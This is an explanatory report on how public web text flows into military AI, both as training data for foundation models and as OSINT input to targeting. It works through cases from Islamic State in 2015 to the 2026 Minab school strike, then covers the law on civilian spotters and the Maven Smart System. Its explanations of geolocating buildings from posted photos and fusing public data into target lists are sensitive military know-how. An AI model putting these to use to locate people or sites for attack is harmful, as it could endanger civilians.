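# Public web text as training data and targeting input for military AI

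## How public text serves as training data and as targeting input

Text people publish on the web reaches armed forces in two ways. Companies collect web pages in bulk to train foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that customers adapt to many tasks. Militaries then license those models. Intelligence analysts also read individual posts, photographs, websites and maps, with or without software, to find people and places their forces may attack and to check what is there. Privacy International's *How Data Drives the Militarisation of Tech* describes how militaries use data to build systems, then feed those systems more data to pick targets.

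According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the Pentagon announced deals in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their AI on classified networks. It is unclear what public text adds to targeting that satellites, informants and intercepted calls do not already supply. It is also unclear who, if anyone, can restrict the text's use: the person who posted it, the company that trained the model, or the government that runs it.

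### From web page to weights

Most training text starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives its copies away, is a standard source. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that one crawl that month captured 2.14 billion pages in two weeks, including 0.7 billion addresses that its crawler had never visited before. Old captures remain in use too. *CuraWeb* (2026), a training dataset, drew on snapshots from 2013 to 2024, which contained only 41.4 billion distinct documents among 184.9 billion captures.

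Few developers publish how they turn crawled pages into training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step for the institute's model of that name. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. They removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and anything a classifier did not recognise as English, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies reduced this to 12.8 billion, deleting all but the most recently crawled version of near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion, and removing long repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the pages by topic and quality score and sampled some groups more heavily than others. In one setting the paper describes, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are dropped and the highest-scoring 5% appear seven times.

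A hypothetical village clinic in a country at war has a one-page website with its name, location, opening hours, telephone number and the name of its doctor. The page is in English because a foreign charity pays for it. A pipeline like this one could easily drop the page for being too short or scoring badly, and the English filter would have removed a version written only in the local language. But none of the steps above checks for names or telephone numbers. Ettinger and colleagues did screen a separate collection of PDFs for personal information, but their test was whether a document was of a type intended for the public, as a clinic's contact page is.

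If the page survives, it goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and predicts the next. The training program then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model that hold what it has learned, to make the correct token slightly more probable in that context. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens at this stage, of which the clinic's page would supply a few hundred.

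After training on a web page, a model retains mostly general information, such as grammar, the way clinics describe themselves, and the province a village lies in if enough pages mention it. It doesn't store the page as a file, though it does retain some passages more or less word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines this memorisation as encoding specific training sequences in the weights so that the model assigns them very high probability. The usual test gives the model 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether it continues with the next 50. The chance of that is the product of 50 probabilities, so even a model that gives each correct token a 99% chance will reproduce the passage only about 60% of the time. At 50% per token, it will do so less than once in a quadrillion attempts.

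*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments which found that extractable memorisation increases with a model's capacity and with the number of times a text recurs in training. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of several books, and some of them in full, while most of the other models tested had memorised far less. Models from several companies had memorised some of the same passages, probably because other websites had quoted them.

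A model is therefore unlikely to memorise a page that appears only once. It is more likely to memorise the clinic's address if aid directories, news stories and map listings all repeat it. Deduplication would not necessarily remove these repeats, because the Olmo 3 team's last pass looked only for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, and an address is much shorter.

A model can give a correct answer without having memorised the source. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes comparing the probability a model assigns to a passage with the probability it assigns to similar text it never trained on, because some sentences are easy to predict. If a model correctly gives a clinic's opening time as eight in the morning, it may have learned the time from the clinic's page or predicted it from the hours of thousands of other clinics.

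### Open-source intelligence and the kill chain

Analysts mined public text long before language models existed. CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* dates the American practice to 1941, when a new government service began translating the foreign press. Intelligence drawn from publicly available material is now called open-source intelligence, or OSINT. The US Department of Defense's *OSINT Strategy 2024–2028* (2023) aims to make it the "first resort" for commanders. The strategy also calls for using OSINT to cue other kinds of collection. For example, a post about unusual traffic on a road could help someone decide where to point a satellite. The strategy predicts that AI will be used both to sift huge quantities of data and to produce false content quickly.

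Information becomes a targeting input when someone uses it to identify, locate or verify a thing or person that may be attacked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the targeting process into six steps, known informally as the kill chain. The steps were written with sensors such as drones and radar aircraft in mind, and public text fits some of them much better than others.

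1. **Find.** Someone detects a possible target, usually in an area that commanders have already chosen to watch. A soldier's photograph of a new base can be that first sign.
2. **Fix.** Analysts confirm what the target is and where it is, precisely enough to attack it. Public material helps through geolocation, which means working out where a picture was taken from clues such as a ridge line or a shop sign.
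3. **Track.** Sensors follow the target without a break. Posts arrive too irregularly to do this job, though a person who posts all day comes close.
4. **Target.** Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to bystanders and obtain approval. They also check the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack.
5. **Engage.** The force confirms that the target is hostile and orders the attack.
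6. **Assess.** Analysts work out what the strike did, and residents' photographs and posts can show damage that a drone camera misses.

Public text can lead an attacker to a building in the first two steps, but in the fourth it can help prevent a strike on that building. The clinic's page is evidence that the place is a clinic, which gives an analyst who reads it a reason to put the address on the no-strike list or to ask why it isn't already there.

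Whether anyone reads the page depends partly on how much time there is. The Air Force normally plans strikes on known targets 72 to 96 hours ahead, which leaves plenty of time to look up a website. When a target appears during the day's operations, the whole targeting process may have to finish in minutes. The page then matters only if someone recorded its contents beforehand or software retrieves it on the spot.

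That software is usually part of a decision support system, a program that gathers and ranks information for commanders, who remain formally responsible for the decision. The US military's Maven Smart System is one. Such a system can shorten the search for a relevant document from hours to seconds, but it can also leave the human reviewer very little time. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated story made with the AI Now Institute, a fictional analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against one man. Its makers say that the technology in the story is in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

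### The same page in the weights and on the screen

The clinic's page can reach a military user through the weights of a model trained on it, or as text that a model or an analyst fetches when it is needed. In the second case, the page goes into the model's input along with the user's question, and the weights do not change. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, similarly distinguish between the model as a data store and the model as a search engine. Their example of a search engine is ChatGPT's research tool, which found the name of someone's cat in a comment inside a web page's code. They add a third role, the inference engine, in which a model deduces things that no document states, such as where an anonymous photograph was taken. Inference draws on both sources, because the model needs what it learned in training to interpret what it has been shown.

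If a clinic moves and an armed group takes over its old building, a model answering from its weights may still place the clinic at the old address. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, was trained on web pages no newer than December 2024 and a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. *LLMLagBench* (2025) showed that other developers' models also often have training data that ends well before release, and that one model frequently has several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. A fetched page is only as current as its owner has kept it, and a village clinic's page may be out of date, but the reader can look for a date.

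A fetched web page has an address that an analyst can cite. Federal News Network reported that a standard signed in December 2024 sets out how US intelligence agencies must reference public and purchased data in their reports. What a model learned in training has no such reference. Ettinger and colleagues can trace some of Olmo 3's output back to training documents, but only because they released all the data. The leading open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) come without their training data. If a model labels a building a barracks based only on its training, the analyst can check this only against other evidence.

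Deleting a page does not affect a model that has already trained on it. It may not keep the page out of later models either, since developers still draw on crawls more than ten years old. Anthropic tells site owners that blocking its training crawler signals that a site's "future materials" should stay out of its training data, and since 30 October 2026 it has also recognised a general "no AI training" signal. Neither signal affects models that have already been trained. Deletion works better against fetching, though not against an analyst who has saved a copy. It may also be a mistake for the clinic, because the page that reveals its location also identifies it as a clinic.

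**Access.** A developer can monitor or cut off a model hosted on servers that it or a partner controls, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Some researchers therefore argue that personal data in open weights spreads the ability to target people. Site owners can list off-limits pages in a file called robots.txt, but the file is only a request. An intelligence officer using an ordinary browser can ignore it, and AI companies honour it to different degrees. OpenAI lets site owners exclude its training crawler, but warns that robots.txt "may not apply" when a ChatGPT user asks for a page. Anthropic says its user-directed fetcher respects the file. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* cites figures for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, a company that tracks AI bots, showing that about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers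 on the European sites discussed reached pages the owners had disallowed.

### Public, purchased and intercepted data

Public text, as used so far, means text that anyone can read without paying. Militaries also buy data from brokers, firms that collect and resell records such as the movements of mobile phones, and they intercept private messages and calls. People have different degrees of control over these sources. They choose what to post, but few know what data the apps on their phones sell, and interception happens without their consent.

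Official language groups published data with purchased data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies, and its *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* defines OSINT as intelligence from "publicly or commercially available information". The agencies' definition of publicly available information itself includes anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase". Outside advisers who reported on purchased data to ODNI (2022) followed that usage but warned that calling bought data public without further explanation "may be affirmatively confusing to intelligence professionals". They excluded wiretapping from the category. Critics of the practice also use this vocabulary: Just Security quotes Anthropic's chief executive on records of Americans' movements and web browsing that the government can buy "from public sources". One such purchase,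 which the news site Motherboard reported in 2020, gave US Special Operations Command access to location data that users of a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads had not published.

The data sold for training and for targeting also overlap. Brokers sell collections of social media posts, sometimes with the pseudonymous authors identified. The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) requires no special handling for a freely available public post, but it treats a purchased post as moderately or highly sensitive if someone has linked the username to a real person.

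The software then combines all its sources. In the Airwars story, the system rates a man named Christo seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army. Its evidence includes Facebook posts and Instagram followers, but also six calls in his telephone company's records and footage from hacked street cameras. The inquiry began with an intercepted, machine-translated text message. A journalist who later learned that the military had "used social media" to pick him would still not know whether the posts had made any difference. Real accounts of strikes often leave this unclear too.

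Taking down the clinic doctor's page would remove a name and a telephone number from the live web, but it would not affect the location records that an app on the doctor's phone had sold. The Space Force's extra safeguards for purchased data would not cover those records either. The safeguards depend on how much information a dataset holds about Americans or people in the United States, and a dataset with none is by definition not sensitive.

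## Strikes linked to online posts, 2015 to 2025

Armed forces rarely disclose what led them to a target. Outsiders usually suspect that a post contributed to a strike because the strike came after it, and they have to guess the steps in between. In one early case, an American general described some of those steps.

### The Islamic State headquarters

In a speech in Arlington, Virginia, on 1 June 2015, General Hawk Carlisle, who led the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, described an airstrike that followed an online post (Air Force Times, 2015). He said that airmen at Hurlburt Field in Florida had been "combing through social media" when they saw a man standing at an Islamic State command post and bragging on an open forum about the group's ability to direct its fighters. The airmen took the building for a headquarters and did "some work" on the lead. About 22 hours later, three guided bombs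 destroyed the building.

Carlisle did not explain how the airmen worked out where the building was. A longer report of the speech, reproduced in ACLU of Massachusetts' *US Air Force bombs building after seeing social media post*, names the unit as the 361st Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Group and notes that Carlisle avoided giving the location. The ACLU of Massachusetts guesses that the position came from metadata, such as the time and place a phone can attach to a picture. The airmen could also have worked out the location from the background of a photograph, or recognised a building that drones were already watching.

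If the metadata contained coordinates, the post supplied both the target and its position, but if drones were already watching the building, analysts learned only its purpose from the post.

The "some work" probably included a good deal of other intelligence. In the same air campaign, an analyst, a pilot or ground troops normally nominated a ground target, and analysts then gathered surveillance video and other material to establish a "pattern of life" around it (Military Times, 2016). Twenty-two hours is less than the three or four days the Air Force usually allows for planned strikes, but it is long enough to send a drone and watch a building for most of a day.

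The evidence for this strike is an official's account. It is good evidence that a post started the search, but poor evidence of how much else the airmen needed. Carlisle was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent the airmen's lead. But the speech was to an Air Force audience and also listed the campaign's successes, including 4,200 strikes and about 13,000 enemy fighters killed, so Carlisle had some reason to make the work sound quick and clever. The published quotations don't give the date of the strike or the number of dead, so outsiders cannot match the story to a particular destroyed building or check who was inside.

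### The Wagner base at Popasna

The best-known Ukrainian case began with a photograph posted online. On 8 August 2022 Sergei Sreda, a pro-Kremlin war correspondent, announced on the messaging service Telegram that he had visited the headquarters of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, in the occupied town of Popasna. One of his pictures showed five people in uniform and, in the top left corner, a Ukrainian sign pointing to the nearest bomb shelter, with the address 12 Myronivska Street. Several small Russian outlets reprinted the report before Sreda deleted it. Ukrainian forces hit the building on the evening of 14 August.

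Ukrainska Pravda's *Event of the day* (2022) retraced the steps an analyst would have taken. The address was on the official list of bomb shelters, and the apartment block there looked like the one in Sreda's picture. Garages behind the block resembled those in a photograph taken after the strike. Two Russian-language outlets, Radio Svoboda and Meduza, compared the pictures and concluded that the strike had hit the building Sreda photographed. The Insider's *AFU hits Wagner PMC base in Popasna, Russian Telegram channels report* noted that nobody knew exactly when Sreda's photographs were taken. That matters a little, because an old photograph might have shown a base that Wagner had since left.

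The number of casualties is less certain than the location of the strike. According to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Says Struck Wagner Mercenary Base in East* (2022), a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel said the strike had killed at least one person and wounded several. Serhiy Haidai, the head of the Luhansk regional administration, said officials were still establishing the number of dead. Sreda had also posed with a man whose blurred face resembled that of Yevgeny Prigozhin, Wagner's owner, which led to rumours that Prigozhin had died in the strike. Ukrainska Pravda found no proof that Prigozhin had been in Popasna, and he lived until August 2023.

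Haidai explicitly linked the strike to the post in a message quoted by BBC's *Ukraine hits Russian Wagner mercenary HQ in east*, writing that Ukrainian forces had hit a headquarters "whose whereabouts were established thanks to a Russian journalist". The BBC could not confirm the connection. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, whose report The Moscow Times summarised, said that Kyiv had "likely" used the post to find the building and had fired HIMARS, an American-supplied rocket system. Haidai ran the region's civil administration and did not command the artillery. He may have heard about the photograph from the officers who planned the strike, or only read about it on Telegram.

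Ukraine had other ways to find the base. Its forces had held Popasna until that May, and a local resident reportedly filmed the aftermath, so people with phones and perhaps Ukrainian sympathies still lived there. If one of them had reported the mercenaries, Ukraine could have protected the informant by crediting a careless journalist.

Sreda said that Wagner had approved the post. Ruslan Leviev, founder of the Conflict Intelligence Team, which investigates wars with open data, suspected that the Russians had exposed the address deliberately, to draw Ukrainian fire and find the launchers. Leviev was speculating within hours of the strike, and Wagner could just as easily have approved the post out of carelessness. It is plausible that the post led Ukraine to the base in Popasna, and one regional official's claim supports this. The photograph closely matches the building, but that does not establish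 how Ukraine first learned of the base.

### Phones and chatbots in Ukraine

A strike less than five months later shows how easily phone signals can be confused with online posts. Just after midnight on 1 January 2023, Ukrainian rockets hit a vocational school in Makiivka, in occupied Donetsk, where newly mobilised Russian soldiers were living. Russia's defence ministry put the dead at 89, while Ukraine claimed several hundred. A Russian general, Sergei Sevryukov, said the main cause was that soldiers had switched on their phones despite a ban, which let Ukraine track the signals and locate them.

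If that is right, the targeting input was intercepted signals, and nobody had to publish anything. Sevryukov's explanation is also an official's account, this time from the side that took the losses, and it blamed dead conscripts. Russian military bloggers instead blamed the officers who had housed so many soldiers in one building, and said Ukraine could have learned about the soldiers from informants.

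Ukraine also asks civilians to report targets directly. In March 2022 its Ministry of Digital Transformation launched a Telegram chatbot, whose name is usually translated as e-Enemy, for residents to report Russian troops and vehicles. Users identify themselves through Diia, the government's app for official documents, which makes it harder for Russians to flood the service with false reports. ePPO, an app released that October, lets people report drones and missiles overhead by pointing a phone towards them and pressing a button. Reports to the chatbot are sent over Telegram as private messages to the state, so other users cannot read them.

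*Time* magazine reported in 2024 that software from the American company Palantir was analysing open-source data and reports from the ground in Ukraine, along with satellite and drone imagery. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told the magazine that the software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Karp was selling the product, and even if his claim is accurate, it does not show how many targets came from residents or public channels.

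The spread of such software makes Carlisle's 22 hours look less remarkable. In *Their Photos Were Posted Online. Then They Were Bombed*, published by RUSI, a British defence institute, RUSI researcher Giangiuseppe Pili says that militaries have used open sources for years. Pili thinks the change is that analysts can now merge different sources into one picture, and do it faster.

### The quarry near Sanaa

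In Yemen in 2025, the post and the strike concerned what was apparently a quarry, whereas in the two main cases so far they concerned a military base. Since 15 March, the United States had been bombing the Houthis, the armed group that controls the capital, Sanaa, to stop their attacks on shipping. On 1 April an X user in Houston, @Galal_Alsalahi, who opposed the Houthis, described what he said was one of their missile launch sites. Another user, @VleckieHond, whose profile gave her location as the Netherlands, drew on this post and satellite images when she published coordinates early that month for what she said was an underground Houthi base.

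Drop Site News' *Pentagon May Have Drawn on Anonymous Social Media Accounts* dates the bombing of the location to 28 April and says that it reportedly killed eight civilians in their homes on the edge of Sanaa. Yemeni outlets reported children among the dead and wounded. The figure of eight comes from Al Masirah, a Houthi-affiliated television channel, which The Tribune cited in reporting a strike on the Bani al-Harith district north of the city. Al Masirah had an obvious interest in reporting civilian deaths, but the figure is not implausible for a strike on houses.

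VleckieHond then apologised, saying that she had privately marked the site only as "possible" and should never have posted it. She published a receipt for a 500-euro donation to charity. She also wrote that she was "fairly certain" that US Central Command did not take its targeting data from Twitter.

Drop Site News argued that VleckieHond's coordinates could have reached a targeting officer, even one who had never heard of her. It said that people in the military knew and respected her work. An April 2024 paper from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US Army's academy, called her an "ever-resourceful analyst" and used her work as the only source for a description of Houthi weapons stores. The Pentagon also spends hundreds of millions of dollars on analytics software, from Palantir and others, that takes in data scraped from social media. But Drop Site News produced no document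 or witness showing that the coordinates reached a targeting officer, and acknowledged that the match "may be a mere coincidence".

The outlet also notes that the West Point paper had discussed military zones around the port of Ras Isa, where an American strike in April 2025 killed at least 74 people. This adds very little evidence that online posts contributed to the strike, because Ras Isa is a large fuel port that the US could find on ordinary maps without a hobbyist's help.

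US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, denied the allegation. According to 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts*, a defence official said the military does not select targets from information that open-source accounts post on social media, but would not say whether the US had bombed the site. CENTCOM had already said that it would not reveal specifics and that it had used "detailed and comprehensive intelligence" to strike over 800 targets.

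The denial clearly covers selecting targets, but it leaves open whether an analyst may see a post, check the place by other means, and then nominate it as a target based on that check. The Pentagon's OSINT strategy encourages such checks, and they would be a sensible way to treat an anonymous tip if done well.

It is also unclear how well US forces checked their targets that spring. Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* (2025) reports that the monitoring group Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in the 52-day campaign, compared with 258 in the previous 23 years of US action in Yemen. Wes Bryant, who used to run the Pentagon's assessments of civilian harm, told Airwars that the US had no partner forces in Yemen and "very limited source intelligence on the ground". Such shortages would make coordinates posted online more tempting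 to use, but they would also make mistakes more likely even if no one used posts from X.

The allegation that the United States bombed a quarry in Yemen because of online posts is disputed. American officials would not confirm that they bombed the quarry, and they deny that it was chosen as a target on the basis of posts. Nobody disputes that the posts and the apology were made.

### When a strike follows a post

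A strike might follow an unrelated post for several reasons, the simplest of which is coincidence. Suppose that hobbyists publish coordinates for 200 suspected military sites in a country, and that each site has a 2% chance of being bombed regardless of the posts. About four of them will be hit, and the chance that at least one will be is about 98%. After a strike, journalists search for posts about the bombed site and find one. They have no reason to write about the 196 or so sites where nothing happened.

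A better approach is to ask how much more likely the strike was if the attackers used the post than if they did not. To use invented numbers for Popasna, suppose Ukraine had a 60% chance of finding and hitting the Wagner base that week if it used Sreda's photograph, and a 20% chance if it did not. The strike is three times as likely with the photograph, so someone who initially saw a 50% chance that Ukraine had used it should raise that to 75% after the strike. Even if Ukraine did use the photograph, on these numbers there is a one-in-three chance that the strike would have happened without it, so the post could have contributed without being necessary.

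The Yemen case is stronger evidence that the US used the posted coordinates, because the post was wrong. Two parties looking for a real headquarters may both find it, but they are much less likely to choose the same harmless quarry independently. If the US had a 2% chance of bombing the quarry with the coordinates and a 0.1% chance without them, using them made the strike 20 times as likely. An observer who took the American denial seriously, and initially put the probability that the US used the coordinates at 5%, would then have reason to raise it to about 51%.

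That calculation assumes that the mistakes were independent, and they may not have been. VleckieHond relied partly on satellite images, and the US has satellites too. If the quarry's tunnels and lorries looked like an underground base from above, American analysts could have made the same error on their own. If the chance of that is 1% rather than 0.1%, the observer should end at about 10%. Much of the disagreement over the allegation is about how likely the analysts were to make that error on their own, which depends on what the quarry looked like from above and on what other intelligence the US had about it, which the public cannot see.

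The time between a post and a strike is limited evidence that one led to the other. 404 Media says the strike came "days" after the misidentification, but by Drop Site News' dates more than three weeks passed, which left plenty of time for other intelligence to arrive. The 22 hours in Carlisle's account left much less. But buildings and tunnels don't move, so a force may put one on a target list and bomb it a month later. A short delay would be stronger evidence if the target were a vehicle.

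Other sources of data also make it harder to tell whether a post led to a strike. Satter's *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (2026) describes reports to military officials that adversaries had used commercially available location data to target US forces in war zones. A soldier who posts a selfie from a base may also have a phone app that sells location data. If missiles then hit the base, journalists can find the selfie but not the location data. According to Militarnyi's *Iran Used Social Media Data and Russian Satellite Imagery* (2026), Iran reportedly studied routines at US bases through social media, fitness apps and mapping services, along with satellite images that Russia probably supplied.

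Posts can also help an attacker after the first strike. In July 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, warned that photographs and videos from troops and journalists were helping Iran to judge the accuracy of its attacks and plan the next ones. Commanders were considering confiscating the phones of personnel in Jordan, according to Ynet's *US troops may be ordered to surrender phones* (2026). Cooper called detailed disclosures "an immediate green light" for a second and worse wave, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US commander warns troops online videos help Iran target American bases*. Footage of a crater shows an attacker whether a missile missed, but it also shows the public how much damage the base suffered, which a military may have its own reasons to conceal.

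The best evidence of whether a post contributed to a strike would be the file on the target, with the date of the first nomination and the source behind it. Armed forces keep these files secret, and their officials speak about them selectively. Carlisle was celebrating a success, Haidai was mocking an enemy, and the official who spoke to 404 Media was answering an accusation that the US had killed eight people based on a stranger's claims. These motives don't make their statements false, but officials' silence about other strikes is poor evidence that posts played no part in them.

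### Whether civilians who report targets lose protection

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts that civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection. The protocol does not define a "direct part", and whether a phone message can count as one is contested.

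The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance on the phrase in 2009. The guidance does not bind states, but lawyers usually start from it. An act must meet three conditions:

- It is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- It causes that harm directly, in one causal step, or forms an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
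- The person's act is designed to support one side against the other.

The argument for removing a civilian spotter's protection from attack is that the spotter is part of the enemy's attack. An artillery crew that cannot see over a hill depends on someone who can, and it matters little whether that person uses a radio or an app. The ICRC accepts this reasoning for tactical information. Under its guidance, an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and phones targeting intelligence to an attacking air force would probably be directly participating in hostilities. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* likewise counts relaying information to direct an airstrike as direct participation. Soldiers under fire could also fairly object if the person correcting the enemy's aim were immune from attack because she wears no uniform.

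On this view, a Ukrainian who sends the chatbot the position of a Russian column, hoping that artillery will hit it, is at serious risk of losing protection while doing so, because she is giving information to a party to the war and intends the harm.

The opposing argument is that her message may not lead to a strike on the column she reported. It may be one of thousands, and officers may compare it with drone footage, decide that another column matters more and fire at something else. She never learns whether they used it. Because people make several decisions between her report and any explosion, it is hard to say that the report causes the harm in a single step or is an integral part of one operation. Some American military lawyers, including Michael Schmitt, consider the ICRC's causal test too narrow. Those who defend a narrow test worry about the people around her, because almost everyone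 in a war zone carries a phone and a soldier at a checkpoint cannot tell a woman reporting a convoy from a woman texting her sister. If reporting by phone removes protection, nervous soldiers may shoot at anyone holding a phone. Under the ICRC's guidance, soldiers should presume, when in doubt, that a civilian is protected.

A public post is less like a spotter's report than a message to an army is. VleckieHond published openly, and there is no public evidence that she coordinated with the US. Even if an American analyst used her coordinates, the military still had to decide to nominate, check and bomb the site. Most lawyers would probably call her contribution indirect. The answer could change if someone posted live corrections during an attack, knowing that the gunners were following the account.

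Sreda's photograph may have helped Ukraine kill Wagner fighters, but he was on Wagner's side and presumably did not mean to help Ukraine, so the third condition is not met. Journalists on dangerous assignments are also civilians under the protocol, as long as they do nothing that forfeits that status. If the man in Carlisle's story was a fighter, the US could lawfully attack him whether or not he posted.

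Interpretations also differ on how long a civilian loses protection from attack. Under the ICRC's interpretation, a civilian who sends one report regains protection when she has finished, perhaps within a minute, so an enemy will seldom identify her in time to attack her lawfully. The American manual rejects a "revolving door" of protection for people who participate repeatedly, so a resident who reports convoys every night might remain a target between messages. Under either interpretation, the enemy may arrest her. Civilians don't have combatants' immunity from prosecution, so an occupying force that finds the chatbot on her phone may put her on trial, but it may not kill her once it has detained her.

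## The school in Minab and the public evidence that it was a school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while parents were coming to collect their children. American targeting data still labelled the building as military, although the school had a website and Google Earth showed its playground. In most of the strikes described so far, people suspected that a public post had led a force to its target, but here public material could have kept the building off the target list.

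### The strike and the dead

Airwars (2026) puts the death toll between 157 and 168. Its researchers compared dozens of sources, rebuilt family trees and identified 157 of the dead by name. At least 123 were children, none older than 13, and most of the adults worked at the school.

Iranian figures for the death toll have varied. The Red Crescent reported 175 dead, and much of the early coverage repeated that number. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives an official total of 168. It also quotes the judiciary's news agency, which announced that at least 110 children had died but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. In April the county prosecutor lowered the overall toll to 156, including 120 pupils and a six-month-old foetus, though Iran's footballers still wore pins with the number 168 when they arrived at the World Cup that summer. Airwars found independent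 sources for 152 of the prosecutor's 156 names, so that list is probably close to right.

The United States has not accepted responsibility. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US at fault for hitting the school through a targeting mistake while attacking a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base, and no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. In May Admiral Cooper told Congress that the attack "correlated with a US strike", but he also described the school as an active IRGC base. President Trump, who said he had not read the Pentagon's report, told reporters in June "I don't think it was us", according to AP (2026).

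Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the administration had still not released them in September (AP, *The Iranian school struck in the war's earliest attacks*). The public therefore knows about the causes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously about the unpublished investigation.

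### What anyone could have looked up

Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a copy of the school's website, archived in 2025, with photographs of girls in pink and white uniforms in class and at play. A local business directory also listed the school, with a photograph of the alley outside, where a sign read "Girls School". A boys' school shared the building.

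Satellite images show that the building was once part of the IRGC base but that a wall separated the two by mid-2015. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The New York Times noted that watchtowers near the building were gone and that the asphalt had a sports field painted on it. By 2018 the building's coloured walls were visible from above. An image from December 2025 appears to show people gathered in the yard.

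Together, the playground, murals, street sign and website with photographs of the pupils leave very little doubt that the site was a school. No single feature would prove this, and military sites can also have walls and football pitches.

The website gave the school's address as "behind Asef Brigade", so it would have needed careful reading. The brigade is reportedly a missile unit of the IRGC's navy, and the school belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the IRGC. Software that scanned the page for military names could have counted it as evidence of a military site, but an analyst who searched for the brigade might have found the school through the address. Neither the school's affiliation nor the jobs of some pupils' parents made it a lawful target.

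Journalists also had an advantage over the analysts because they knew that a missile had hit a school and knew the school's name. An analyst with coordinates and the label "naval facility" would have had to search by location, probably in Persian, or look closely at a recent image. Neither is difficult, but the label gave the analyst no reason to do either.

### How the target record stayed wrong

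The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of places that US forces might attack. Each has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and that its automated replacement is years late.

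In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes in Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, and the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. When CENTCOM officers prepared coordinates for the war, they used DIA data that labelled the school building as a military target. It's unclear what they thought was inside. One of The Washington Post's sources said the building was on the target list as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area.

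The old imagery that reports of the strike usually blame may be only part of the explanation. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the painted walls had been visible for a year and the analyst spotted the change. If so, a careful look at the old imagery might have been enough to identify the school.

Several other checks could have caught the mistake:

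- **Newer images.** When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are expected to check it against material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. In March investigators did not yet know why nobody had.
- **Vetting.** An optional procedure tests the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but whether it used this procedure is unclear.
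- **The no-strike list.** The former Pentagon official Wes Bryant told AP that cuts to the office updating the list had stopped the work. Staff had known that the list was out of date.
- **Civilian-harm staff.** Bloomberg reported in September that CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site, according to a summary by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

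American forces had made a similar mistake in 1999, before Maven existed. The CIA, relying partly on outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

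### What Maven Smart System does

In the Iran campaign, US forces processed their targets with Maven Smart System, the decision support system that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description. The system collects drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and other material, and displays it on a single map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added more. Computer-vision models recognise objects in images and mark possible targets with yellow boxes for people to check.

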